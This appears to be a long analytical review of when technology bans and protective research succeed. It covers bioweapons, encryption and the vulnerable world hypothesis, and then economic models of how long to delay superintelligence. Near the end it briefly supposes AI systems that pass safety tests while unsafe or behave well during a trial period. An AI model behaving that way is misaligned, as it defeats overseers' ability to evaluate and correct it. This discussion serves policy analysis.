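Bostrom and colleagues concede that many past unilateral acts now look admirable, which counts against their own principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies were perhaps so deferential that they benefited from a little recklessness. Both explanations are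 plausible but hard to check. However, people can recover from a leak or a heresy that turns out badly, so a good record with those is weak support for acting unilaterally with a pathogen.

The unilateralist's curse can also block a good restriction. If a treaty needs the consent of ten countries, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the treaty fails about 65% of the time. A ban that works only if every country takes part therefore faces this problem when countries decide whether to join, and again every year when they decide whether to comply.

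Sandberg points out that the same arithmetic favours useful safety research, because a project needs only one willing funder. If ten funders look at a good proposal and each has a 10% chance of seeing its merit, there is a 65% chance that at least one will fund it. This is an advantage over a ban, at least for projects that one funder can afford. But a single enthusiast can also fund dangerous work that looks protective, as some critics think happened with influenza experiments.

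### The vulnerable world hypothesis

How much a breach of a restriction matters depends on what one group or person could do with the technology. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball so far by luck.

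His main illustration is an imaginary history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the chain reaction, wants to stop others from publishing on the subject. He can persuade them only by explaining why, which spreads the secret. If the government then closes every physics department, the banned students wonder what the danger is, and some of them work it out.

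Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone abhors, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. "Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade, so it includes many disasters that are not existential.

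Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) describes how a civilization could live in such a world without suspecting it. He imagines a planet covered in grains of magnesium, with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which smothers flames. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. But once they learned enough chemistry, one of them could ignite the ground with a little oxygen and a spark, and the burning magnesium would release more oxygen from the air. Nielsen also sketches the opposite view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", that such destructive capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear.

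If the world is vulnerable, the remedy depends on who can do the damage. Bostrom thinks ordinary regulation can handle harm that builds up slowly from the actions of millions of people. If a weapon gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first, preventing its use requires an authority that can bind states. If anyone could make a weapon at home, police would have to be able to stop almost every attempt.

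To show what this last task might involve, he described a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI software would scan the recordings for suspicious activity and send anything it found to an officer, who could dispatch a drone or the police. Bostrom calculated that monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

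He did not recommend building it. He noted that it could protect despots from rebellion and expose people with unpopular beliefs to persecution, and that political progress might end if a bad ideology captured a world government. He argued that the possibility of a black ball is a reason for stronger policing and global governance, but left open whether it outweighs these dangers. By his own earlier definition, a permanent world tyranny might itself be an existential disaster, so measures meant to reduce existential risk could also add to it.

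The journalist Kelsey Piper doubted in *Vox* that universal surveillance would be as benign as Bostrom hoped, since police could still enforce the law selectively and governments could still criminalize harmless conduct. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that people need not assume technological development will continue. Bostrom's answer to the first point was that one attacker is enough with some weapons, and he estimated that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. The second point is fairer, but stopping development would mean ending invention almost everywhere, which Bostrom thought both unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself.

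People who would use such a weapon would also be hard to pick out because they are rare. Bostrom found it plausible that more than one person in a million would use one whatever the penalty. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 would pick out about 1,000 innocent people for every real plotter. He guessed that after the loss of a few great cities the public would accept locking up 100 innocent people per plotter, but keeping to that ratio would require a false alarm rate of one in 10,000. If the system caught 99% of the plotters, it would still miss 80.

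Bostrom was more willing to support narrow limits. He called general relinquishment "exceedingly unpromising" but thought it sensible to discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for making bombs easier to build. He also suggested that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that not everyone could buy a synthesis machine. Such restrictions leave most of science alone and are close to what Kurzweil had called fine-grained relinquishment.

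### Biological weapons and dangerous biology

The Biological Weapons Convention, Joy's model for relinquishment, came into force in 1975. It forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it allows work for protective and other peaceful purposes and has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it with a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Around the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, an organization that disguised weapons research as civilian biotechnology. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The deception lasted most of two decades, until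 President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Most other states seem never to have built biological weapons. Sandberg credits a strong taboo and broad political agreement. Another explanation is that armies have little use for a weapon that acts slowly, drifts with the wind and may infect their own troops. That may be why many governments gave up such weapons readily, but it does not explain why the Soviet Union, which already had nuclear weapons, wanted biological ones too. The treaty on chemical weapons does have an inspectorate, and Sandberg considers its enforcement fairly effective, although some states have still used them. This suggests that inspection helps, but chemical arsenals are also easier to inspect because they are bulkier than collections of germs.

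Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves without a treaty. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines and most of the work resumed. Bostrom and colleagues cite it as a case of a group escaping the unilateralist's curse by deciding together.

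The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and 1975 was an easy case. It lasted about seven months, and everybody knew what would end it. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and nobody was yet selling products made with it. Genentech, the first big company to do so, opened in 1976. The feared disaster did not happen in the decades of genetic engineering after the guidelines, but this is weak evidence that they prevented one, because the danger may have been small all along.

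The American pause on gain-of-function research was more contentious. This research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading through the air between mammals. After several accidents at government laboratories in 2014, the White House halted new federal funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health soon exempted ten. The government ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

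The pause worked as a restriction on federal money because an agency can simply decline to pay. It did not bind private or foreign laboratories, though the government asked other researchers to stop voluntarily. In 2016 officials decided that the pause did not cover American-funded experiments in Wuhan that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses, a decision that critics attacked after the Covid-19 pandemic began. Supporters of gain-of-function research thought it protective because it might show which viruses to watch and help in designing vaccines. A funder who agreed could have justified supporting it as differential technological development.

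The most recent case concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms, so immune systems might fail to recognize it and natural predators might be unable to digest it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror life, warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to create one, and funders not to support attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

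It is too early to say whether this restraint will last, but conditions favor it. The scientists thought that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, building one would take great skill and money, and almost nobody needs one. The proposal would still allow research on mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs. Restraint could become harder to maintain as synthetic biology gets cheaper. The scientists also faced Szilard's dilemma, because they could not explain the danger well enough to convince their colleagues without revealing it to everyone else.

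### Blinding lasers, weather weapons and cloning

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is often cited as a ban that came in time. The Red Cross praised it as the first since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets to outlaw a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle. The danger was real, since a Chinese company was already offering such a laser for sale in 1995. Most governments have supported the protocol, and Sandberg judges that interest in these weapons is low. But the protocol may have worked mainly because its members gave up so little. Armies have many other ways to disable enemy soldiers, and lasers that only dazzle remain legal.

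The 1977 convention on environmental modification forbids the hostile use of techniques that would have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, such as changing an enemy's weather. The United States had seeded clouds during the Vietnam War, with limited and unreliable results. Nobody has since produced an effective weather weapon. Sandberg includes the treaty among the more successful restrictions, but it deserves little credit for the fact that countries haven't used a technology that didn't work.

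Human cloning is similar. After British scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of people, and there has been no confirmed case. Sandberg attributes this to very low demand. The method was also inefficient and dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and a doctor who took such risks with human pregnancies would have had few defenders. Restraint was weaker where the expected benefit was larger. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited in the hope of protecting them from HIV, and he later went to prison for it.

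### Encryption

The US government's attempt to control encryption in the 1990s shows how restrictions can fail when demand is high and copying is easy. Officials worried that criminals and foreign powers would use strong encryption, so they limited its export. Software companies generally had to weaken the versions they sold abroad. Supporters of PGP, a strong encryption program, got around the rules by printing its source code in books, which the government did not restrict. Volunteers overseas then scanned the pages back into computers. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000.

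Sandberg blames the failure of the encryption controls on the portability of algorithms and code and on the growth of trade over the internet. Lobbying by American companies, which complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, also contributed. The controls delayed the spread of strong encryption for some years, but they also unintentionally left many websites vulnerable. In 2015 researchers found that many sites still accepted the old, deliberately weak keys, which attackers could use to break into supposedly secure connections.

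### When bans work

From these cases and others, Sandberg draws three conditions under which a ban can work:

- The technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious.
- Nobody wants it, or only a few people do.
- There is a single point of decision and enforcement.

Bans tend to fail if people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, if the incentives to have it are strong, or if many regulators, developers and customers are involved. The general principles of nuclear weapons leaked long ago, but enriching uranium still takes special plants and materials, which governments can monitor. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has had one.

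A restriction enforced at a single point can work despite considerable demand. A 2006 United States law stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites. Gamblers found ways around it, but it kept a large market aimed at Americans from growing. Sandberg also thinks that research and commerce are easier to restrain than the technology itself, because scientists usually work in the open and want funding, and companies avoid legal uncertainty, whereas criminals are already breaking the law.

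When a government withdraws funding for research, other funders can replace it. A 1996 law ended US federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, which affected most work on embryonic stem cells. Private donors and some states funded this work instead, and the field continued.

A restriction can also work by making a technology less profitable. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, criticizes Bostrom's early view that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop. He thinks public opposition to nuclear power made certain kinds of reactor so costly to develop that nobody has built them. To the objection that these reactors therefore lacked commercial potential, he answers that this potential was never fixed and that public sentiment changed it. He compares an imperfect ban to a house lock, which is worth having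 although it won't stop a determined burglar.

Sandberg's conditions are sensible, but he and everyone else in this debate have relied on cases that people remember, not a random sample. Lists of such cases are unlikely to include technologies that were quietly abandoned at an early stage or violations that nobody discovered. If Pasechnik had not defected, the Biological Weapons Convention might have looked like a complete success for longer. Governments also tend to ban what they can easily do without, so low demand may explain both why a ban exists and why people obey it. With so few cases, we cannot separate the effect of low demand from that of the ban.

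The cases give some idea of how often restrictions are breached. But no breach on the list could have ended humanity, so we can't tell from them how hard governments would try to prevent a breach if they believed that a single one would be fatal.

### When protective technology can come first

Differential technological development also has conditions. In a 2022 paper, Sandberg, Jonas Sandbrink and others name two basic ones. People must be able to anticipate what a technology will do and to change when it arrives relative to other technologies. They conclude that both are "sometimes viable".

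Attempts to predict how research will be used can fail badly. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how surfaces reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military value and allowed him to publish it. American engineers later used a translation to help design the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier if the danger comes from the defining feature of a technology, as with a pathogen altered to spread faster. It is also easier when a technology improves by small steps or spreads slowly, because people can learn from early versions.

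Nielsen is less confident, and finds that thoughtful people often disagree about what counts as protective. A missile shield, for example, may make a country more willing to attack, since it has less reason to fear retaliation. He thinks vaccines are protective on balance, but an army could vaccinate its own side and then release the disease. He concludes that several independent people should judge whether a project reduces risk and keep reviewing the answer.

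The Manhattan Project and the Moon landings show that governments can bring a technology forward by perhaps a decade or more. Sandberg considers them poor models because both used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race. He thinks solar power is a better one. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped. After ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase, a panel costs about 11% of its original price (0.8¹⁰). Early support for an uncompetitive product therefore led to much lower prices once sales began to grow. But solar panels already worked when governments started to subsidize them, and a subsidy cannot lower the price of something that nobody knows how to make.

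Sandberg also thinks a protective technology has the best chance if it acts directly on the problem, if people can agree on how to measure its success, and if researchers can improve an existing standard method. It should be cheap enough to spread widely and should not create new dangers. It also helps if the field is neglected. He expects opposition when people see the contest as zero-sum and view resources for protection as a loss to somebody else. The work need not start early, however. In an earlier version of the paper, Sandberg, Sandbrink and their colleagues add that a protective technology can still be useful after a harmful one has spread widely, as clean energy has been with fossil fuels.

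### Both sets of conditions applied to AI

Advanced AI now meets Sandberg's first condition for a ban, because training it requires huge data centres. Some stages of the supply chain for their chips have very few suppliers. Nielsen points to ASML, a Dutch company with an effective monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips. The United States has pressed ASML since 2018 to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead was surprisingly hard to copy, and he thought catching up might take well over a decade. This makes ASML close to a single point of enforcement for new hardware, though not for chips that companies have already bought.

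The demand for AI is a strong reason to doubt that a ban would hold. Sandberg describes the technology as a way of multiplying human ability indefinitely, and probably nothing on his list was wanted so much by so many companies and armies. A finished model is also easy to copy, and running it takes far less equipment than training it. Even if nobody stole a model, the ban would weaken over time because, as Nielsen noted in early 2024, small teams can often outperform a leading system a few years after it appears.

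AI is thus like nuclear weapons while developers are training a model, and like encryption software once they have released it. The record suggests that governments would have a reasonable chance of limiting the largest training runs for some years if the few countries able to host them agreed, but a poor chance of recalling a model already in circulation. Asilomar is an encouraging precedent for a short pause with a clear end, although the biologists who agreed to it did not risk losing customers.

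Safety research on AI fits the other list only partly. Alignment has many possible funders, which is an advantage by Sandberg's arithmetic. But it lacks an agreed measure of success, since an unsafe system may pass its tests, and nobody has a standard method known to work on a superintelligence. AI is also a general-purpose technology, the kind whose effects Sandberg considers hardest to evaluate in advance. By contrast, better screening of DNA orders acts directly on one danger, improves an existing method and is easy to test.

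## Economic models of when to fund research and when to slow down, 2012 to 2026

Climate economists had already compared funding better technology with restricting harmful technology. In most of their early models, policy could not affect how fast technology improved, so the main question was how quickly to cut emissions. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) presented a model in which researchers choose what to work on. Economists could use it to study how much a government should rely on research, how much on restriction, and for how long.

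### Clean and dirty technology

In their model, firms produce goods from a clean input, such as solar energy, and a dirty one, such as coal. Scientists improve the machines of whichever sector they expect to be more profitable. A 10% improvement is worth more on a machine that is already good, and a larger sector has more customers for new machines. Both effects draw scientists to the more advanced sector. A third effect draws them to the backward sector, which produces less and can therefore charge more for its output.

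If the two inputs are good substitutes, the first two effects are stronger than the third. The dirty sector starts ahead, so scientists improve its machines and it gets further ahead, until pollution passes a point of no return. A subsidy for clean research can prevent this by moving scientists to clean machines. Once those machines are good enough, scientists will prefer to work on them without the subsidy, and the government can end it.

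How long the government must intervene depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between clean and dirty inputs when prices change. With the values Acemoglu and colleagues chose for the rest of the model, a temporary subsidy can prevent disaster if the elasticity is at least 1.5 and the environment starts in good enough condition. Between 1 and 1.5, dirty production keeps growing even after all the scientists have moved to clean technology, so the intervention has to be permanent. Below 1, the economy cannot do without the dirty input, and only an end to growth will prevent disaster.

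Even where a subsidy would be enough, the best policy adds a carbon tax. The tax deals with the harm from today's emissions, while the subsidy makes up for inventors ignoring the benefit to later researchers who build on their work. A government could use the tax alone to push scientists into the clean sector, but the tax would have to be much higher, and people would lose more income in the meantime. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the initial tax would have to be 40 times as high.

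Delay is also harmful, because scientists spend the extra years improving dirty machines, which leaves clean ones further behind. If the two are close substitutes and the discount rate (how much less people value future benefits than present ones) is very low, waiting ten years reduces welfare as much as a permanent 8.5% cut in consumption.

For AI, the closest equivalent to a clean input would be a safe design that could do the same jobs as an unsafe one. With such a design, temporary support for it and a temporary restriction on its rival might be enough. Much of today's alignment research instead tries to make existing kinds of model less dangerous, which is more like fitting a filter to a coal plant. Acemoglu and colleagues found that subsidies for cleaning up existing machines could still prevent disaster, but that they had to be permanent and reduced long-run growth, because the clean-up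 work never replaced the dirty technology.

An earlier version of the paper, by Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2009), models a world of two regions, with encouraging results for partial agreements. If clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes, regulation in the richer region alone may prevent a global disaster, because the poorer region can copy the improved clean machines. A few countries could likewise make AI safer everywhere if their research produced a safe design that everyone else wanted to use. They could not rely on this if the safe design were slower or more expensive.

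The comparison is limited because one developer willing to pay a tax on AI development might be enough to cause a catastrophe, even though the tax, like an imperfect ban, would reduce the number of dangerous systems.

### How much policy did for solar power

Scientists respond to prices. Patents for energy-saving inventions have followed the price of energy, and air conditioners became more efficient after the oil price rises of the 1970s. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reviews later work and finds ample evidence of the same kind.

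Solar power is the best-known case of a clean technology catching up. Its price falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, and this learning curve makes early subsidies look like a bargain. Raising cumulative output from 1 unit to 2 cuts the price by the same percentage as raising it from 1,000 to 2,000, but requires buying only one more unit instead of a thousand.

But the curve doesn't prove that buying panels made them cheaper. People also buy more panels when the price falls for other reasons. The climate economist William Nordhaus also pointed out that if output grows steadily, nobody can distinguish learning from improvements that would have come with time anyway. If output doubled every two and a half years, for example, a fall of 20% per doubling would look exactly like a fall of 8.5% a year. Solar companies also benefited from the computer industry's work on silicon.

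In 2018, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik broke the cost of a solar panel into its physical causes, such as cell efficiency, silicon prices and factory size, and worked out what had changed each of them. The cost had fallen by about 97% between 1980 and 2012, and they attributed roughly 60% of that decline to policies that enlarged the market, which gave companies a reason to do their own research and build bigger plants. Any such division involves judgement, but it is much better evidence than the curve alone.

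These policies were mostly subsidies and guaranteed prices, like those Germany introduced in 2000. Carbon taxes were low or absent in most of the world. Solar power is therefore a good example of what support for a technology can achieve, but it provides little evidence about restriction. World coal use was still at a record high in 2024, long after solar panels had become cheap, which shows why Acemoglu and colleagues wanted both support and restriction.

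### State risk, step risk and how long to wait

Climate damage builds up gradually, but much of the danger from superintelligence might come when somebody first builds or releases it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war, accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. A step risk, or transition risk, arises once, when people make a dangerous change.

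Delay gives researchers time to reduce the step risk, but it also prolongs the state risks, which an aligned superintelligence might have removed. McAleese (2022) compared these two effects year by year in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. On these estimates, another year's delay would reduce the total risk if all the other risks added up to less than 1% a year.

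Natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes are far below that. McAleese used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century, or about 0.0001% a year. Ord's estimates for human-made dangers other than AI, mainly engineered pandemics and unforeseen threats, total about 9% per century, or roughly 0.1% a year. These figures favor delay. All of them are guesses, but the estimate of research progress would have to be about ten times too high to reverse that conclusion.

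The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how long a wait might be worthwhile. Let s be the state risk per year and P the step risk if the transition happened today. Suppose that safety research reduces the step risk at a steady proportional rate k, so that after t years it is P·e^(−kt). As long as the risks are small, the total is roughly

st + P·e^(−kt).

Waiting another year is worthwhile while the fall in the second term exceeds the rise in the first. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

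t = ln(kP/s)/k.

With P = 20%, k = 0.1 and s = 0.2%, the best wait is about 23 years. Over that time, the state risk adds up to 4.6% and the step risk falls to 2%, for a total of 6.6%, compared with 20% without waiting. The table shows what happens if only the speed of safety research changes.

| Safety progress (k) | Best wait | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | none | 20% |
| 2% a year | 35 years | 17% |
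| 5% a year | 32 years | 10% |
| 10% a year | 23 years | 6.6% |
| 50% a year | 8 years | 2% |

In this model, research and delay each make the other more valuable. If k is 1% or less, waiting gains nothing, because the state risk grows at least as fast as the step risk falls. Research is useless without some delay, because even a high k cannot reduce the risk of a transition that happens today.

Most of the benefit of waiting comes early. With k at 10%, the first year of waiting removes 1.9 percentage points of step risk and adds 0.2 points of state risk. A ten-year wait reduces total risk to 9.4%, and another thirteen years remove less than three more points. A government that could not sustain a 23-year wait would still gain a lot from a shorter one, although the measures proposed in 2026 might not achieve even a shorter wait.

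The formula assumes that research would continue at the same pace during the delay, that the state risk would stay constant and that everyone would wait. McAleese noted that war could increase the risk from AI. The risk could also increase if computing power builds up during a delay and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards, a problem known as a hardware overhang.

Whoever decides when to stop waiting may also have different aims from humanity as a whole. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay that weighs state risk against transition risk, found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity. Selfish developers who valued their own survival would accept more risk. Better safety methods might even increase the risk if they led such developers to launch a system they would otherwise have thought too dangerous.

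### Whether faster growth lowers the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, asked what would happen if all technology advanced faster. They began with state risk alone. Each level of technology carries some yearly chance of catastrophe, and the total risk depends on that chance and on how long civilization stays at each level. For example, a period with a risk of 0.5% a year carries about an 18% chance of catastrophe if it lasts 40 years and about 10% if it lasts 20.

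Faster growth can therefore reduce the total risk even when it increases the risk in the near future. If no safe period lies ahead, catastrophe will eventually happen whatever the speed of growth. Stopping permanently at the present level would not prevent catastrophe either, unless the yearly risk there fell towards zero. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of survival is only 37% over 1,000 years and less than 1% over 5,000.

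This is a strong argument against permanent stagnation, but a weak one against a temporary pause. At a risk of 0.1% a year, a 20-year pause would add only about 2% to the total.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also gave a reason to expect a safer period. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. Under the best policy, the yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, which some kinds of pollution have followed in countries that grew rich. In their model, this policy lowers the risk fast enough for long-term survival only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer.

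In their example, the yearly risk is now about 0.1% and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise this chance by 0.7 percentage points, much less than the roughly ten points gained from a ten-year delay in the illustration above, where the danger came from the transition itself. The two sets of numbers are not estimates of the same thing, but people who expect AI to dominate existential risk should care more about the transition than about the general pace of growth.

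Speed has an ambiguous effect on transition risk. If each new technology carries a separate, fixed risk, developing technologies faster only brings those risks forward. If developing several at once makes each more dangerous, faster growth increases the total risk. A good policy response makes speed more likely to reduce the risk, partly because one safety measure may cover many experiments. For example, monitoring sewage for new diseases protects against accidents at any number of laboratories. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledged that other precautions, such as safety equipment, have to be paid for at every laboratory.

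Trammell and Aschenbrenner revised their paper in December 2025 and now conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. A passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) allows that this rate may have an upper limit, since transition risk can rise steeply with the pace of experimentation.

These findings do not justify building advanced AI as quickly as possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner considered faster progress in all technologies, including defences, and accepted that speeding up vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens might work better. They also assumed that governments would choose the best safety policy. In one of their counterexamples, protective measures improve as time passes, regardless of technological progress, and faster growth then makes eventual catastrophe certain. AI would resemble this counterexample if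 laws and safety methods took a fixed number of years to develop, however capable the models became.

### Trading growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Chad Jones asked how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. In his simplest model, using AI raises incomes by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. A single planner decides how many years to use it before switching it off, after which the risk ends and people keep the higher income.

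The planner should stop when the growth rate equals the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones started this value at 6. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the expected loss is at first 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%. The value of life rises as people get richer, and the planner stops when that value reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how fast the benefit of extra consumption diminishes. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, the planner uses AI for 40 years, making people about 55 times as rich at a 33% cumulative risk of extinction. If the benefit diminishes faster, at a rate economists also consider reasonable, the planner stops after about four and a half years, with incomes up by 57% and a cumulative risk of about 4%. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the planner never starts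 in either case, because the expected loss is 12% from the beginning.

The results change again if AI also lengthens lives. A very rich person gains little from more money but may still want many more years of life, so medical progress can justify a risk that higher income cannot. The model also favours AI by assuming that people can switch off a dangerous system and keep everything they have gained from it. It leaves out safety progress, but Houlden's 2024 extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, allowed a pause to make AI safer. An error in the extension's code hid some of the cases in which pausing was best until it was corrected in August 2025.

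In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones next considered paying to reduce the risk. American regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million or more, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth at least $100,000 to an average person, more than a year's output per head. If the danger were spread over 20 years, it could be worth spending 5% of national income every year to remove it. Jones also pointed to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

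The calculation estimates the value of removing the risk, but spending may not remove it. Jones therefore varied both the size of the risk and the effectiveness of spending. In most cases the best amount to spend was still at least 1% of national income, even if people cared nothing for future generations. For the United States that is about $300 billion a year, thousands of times the $50 million or so that the world spent on reducing the gravest AI risks in 2020. A field with few trained researchers probably couldn't use that much money well at first.

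In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) also found that people should spend heavily on safety, and that in some cases they would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. So the same kind of reasoning can support research or restriction, depending on how large the risk is and how far spending can reduce it.

These authors ask what one sensible decision-maker would do, but competing companies may act differently. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the market exceeds a certain size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous on arrival depends on whether the market is above that size. A larger safety budget might therefore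 not be spent on safety unless the firms' incentives also changed.

### Adopting a technology slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, also models restriction, but of the use of a technology that already exists. The technology raises productivity, but nobody knows at first whether it will lead to disastrous misuse. People learn more over time, but if the technology turns out badly, some industries may be unable to stop using it.

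The best policy is to adopt a potentially dangerous new technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster as the evidence becomes reassuring. Companies left alone adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. Taxing its use at the same rate in every industry helps, but it is usually better to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries for longer.

Acemoglu and Lensman also found that if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. A more capable system brings greater benefits, but it can also do more harm where its adoption can't be reversed.

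In their model, people survive the disasters, and delay helps by providing information even if no one does safety research. Such a delay suits a technology whose faults appear gradually in ordinary use. It offers less protection against an AI system that could cause a catastrophe before its developers released it, or one that behaved well throughout the trial period.

### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

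Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considered only the interests of people already alive. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die anyway. If a successful superintelligence kept their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If they would otherwise live another 40 years on average, launching it immediately would increase their life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone exceeded 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

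The 97% figure depends heavily on how much the promised medicine would extend life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. Maximizing average life expectancy is also a poor guide to what people want. Bostrom noted that few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He used the 97% figure as a starting point, then considered the possibility that waiting would make the launch safer.

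The best delays calculated in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are mostly short. Its tables give a delay of about eight months if the initial risk is 20% and research reduces it by 10% a year, and a little over nine years if the initial risk is 50%. The best delay is shorter when research progresses very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little.

Bostrom then assumed that safety research would be most productive once AGI existed and researchers could study it directly. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after AGI arrives, at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly later. The best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause before releasing it. In one case, the initial risk is 20% and AGI would normally arrive in five years. If developers could build it now instead, the best plan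 would be to do so and wait 1.3 years before release. This depends on developers being able to contain a finished AGI for more than a year and on rivals letting them wait. Bostrom also warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

He also found that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. If some other medical advance greatly reduced death rates, everyone could wait longer. For a system that was ready now and had a 50% initial risk, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3. Narrow AI for drug research could therefore weaken the case for hurrying towards superintelligence.

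The mathematician Olle Häggström, a critic of the race to superintelligence, read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing. In *Full speed ahead*, he called this position abhorrent in present circumstances. Another critic, in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, expected people to quote its surgery comparison in support of acceleration while ignoring the comparison's narrow assumptions. A reply that appears to be Bostrom's said he would not endorse the paper's stance all things considered, but it might form part of a more plausible view.

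### The assumptions behind the disagreement

The invented illustration and one of Bostrom's examples start from almost the same figures, a 20% risk that research reduces by about 10% a year, but the best wait is 23 years in the first and eight months in the second. Nearly all of the difference comes from which deaths count as a harm of waiting. The illustration includes only disasters that would end humanity, at 0.2% a year. Bostrom counts every death, or about 2.5% a year if people have an average of 40 years left to live. With 2.5% in the formula, waiting gains nothing.

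Someone who gives equal weight to future people will usually favour the longer wait. Ordinary deaths are still terrible on this view, but extinction also prevents all later generations from existing. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers existential risk, but he left that perspective out of the 2026 paper.

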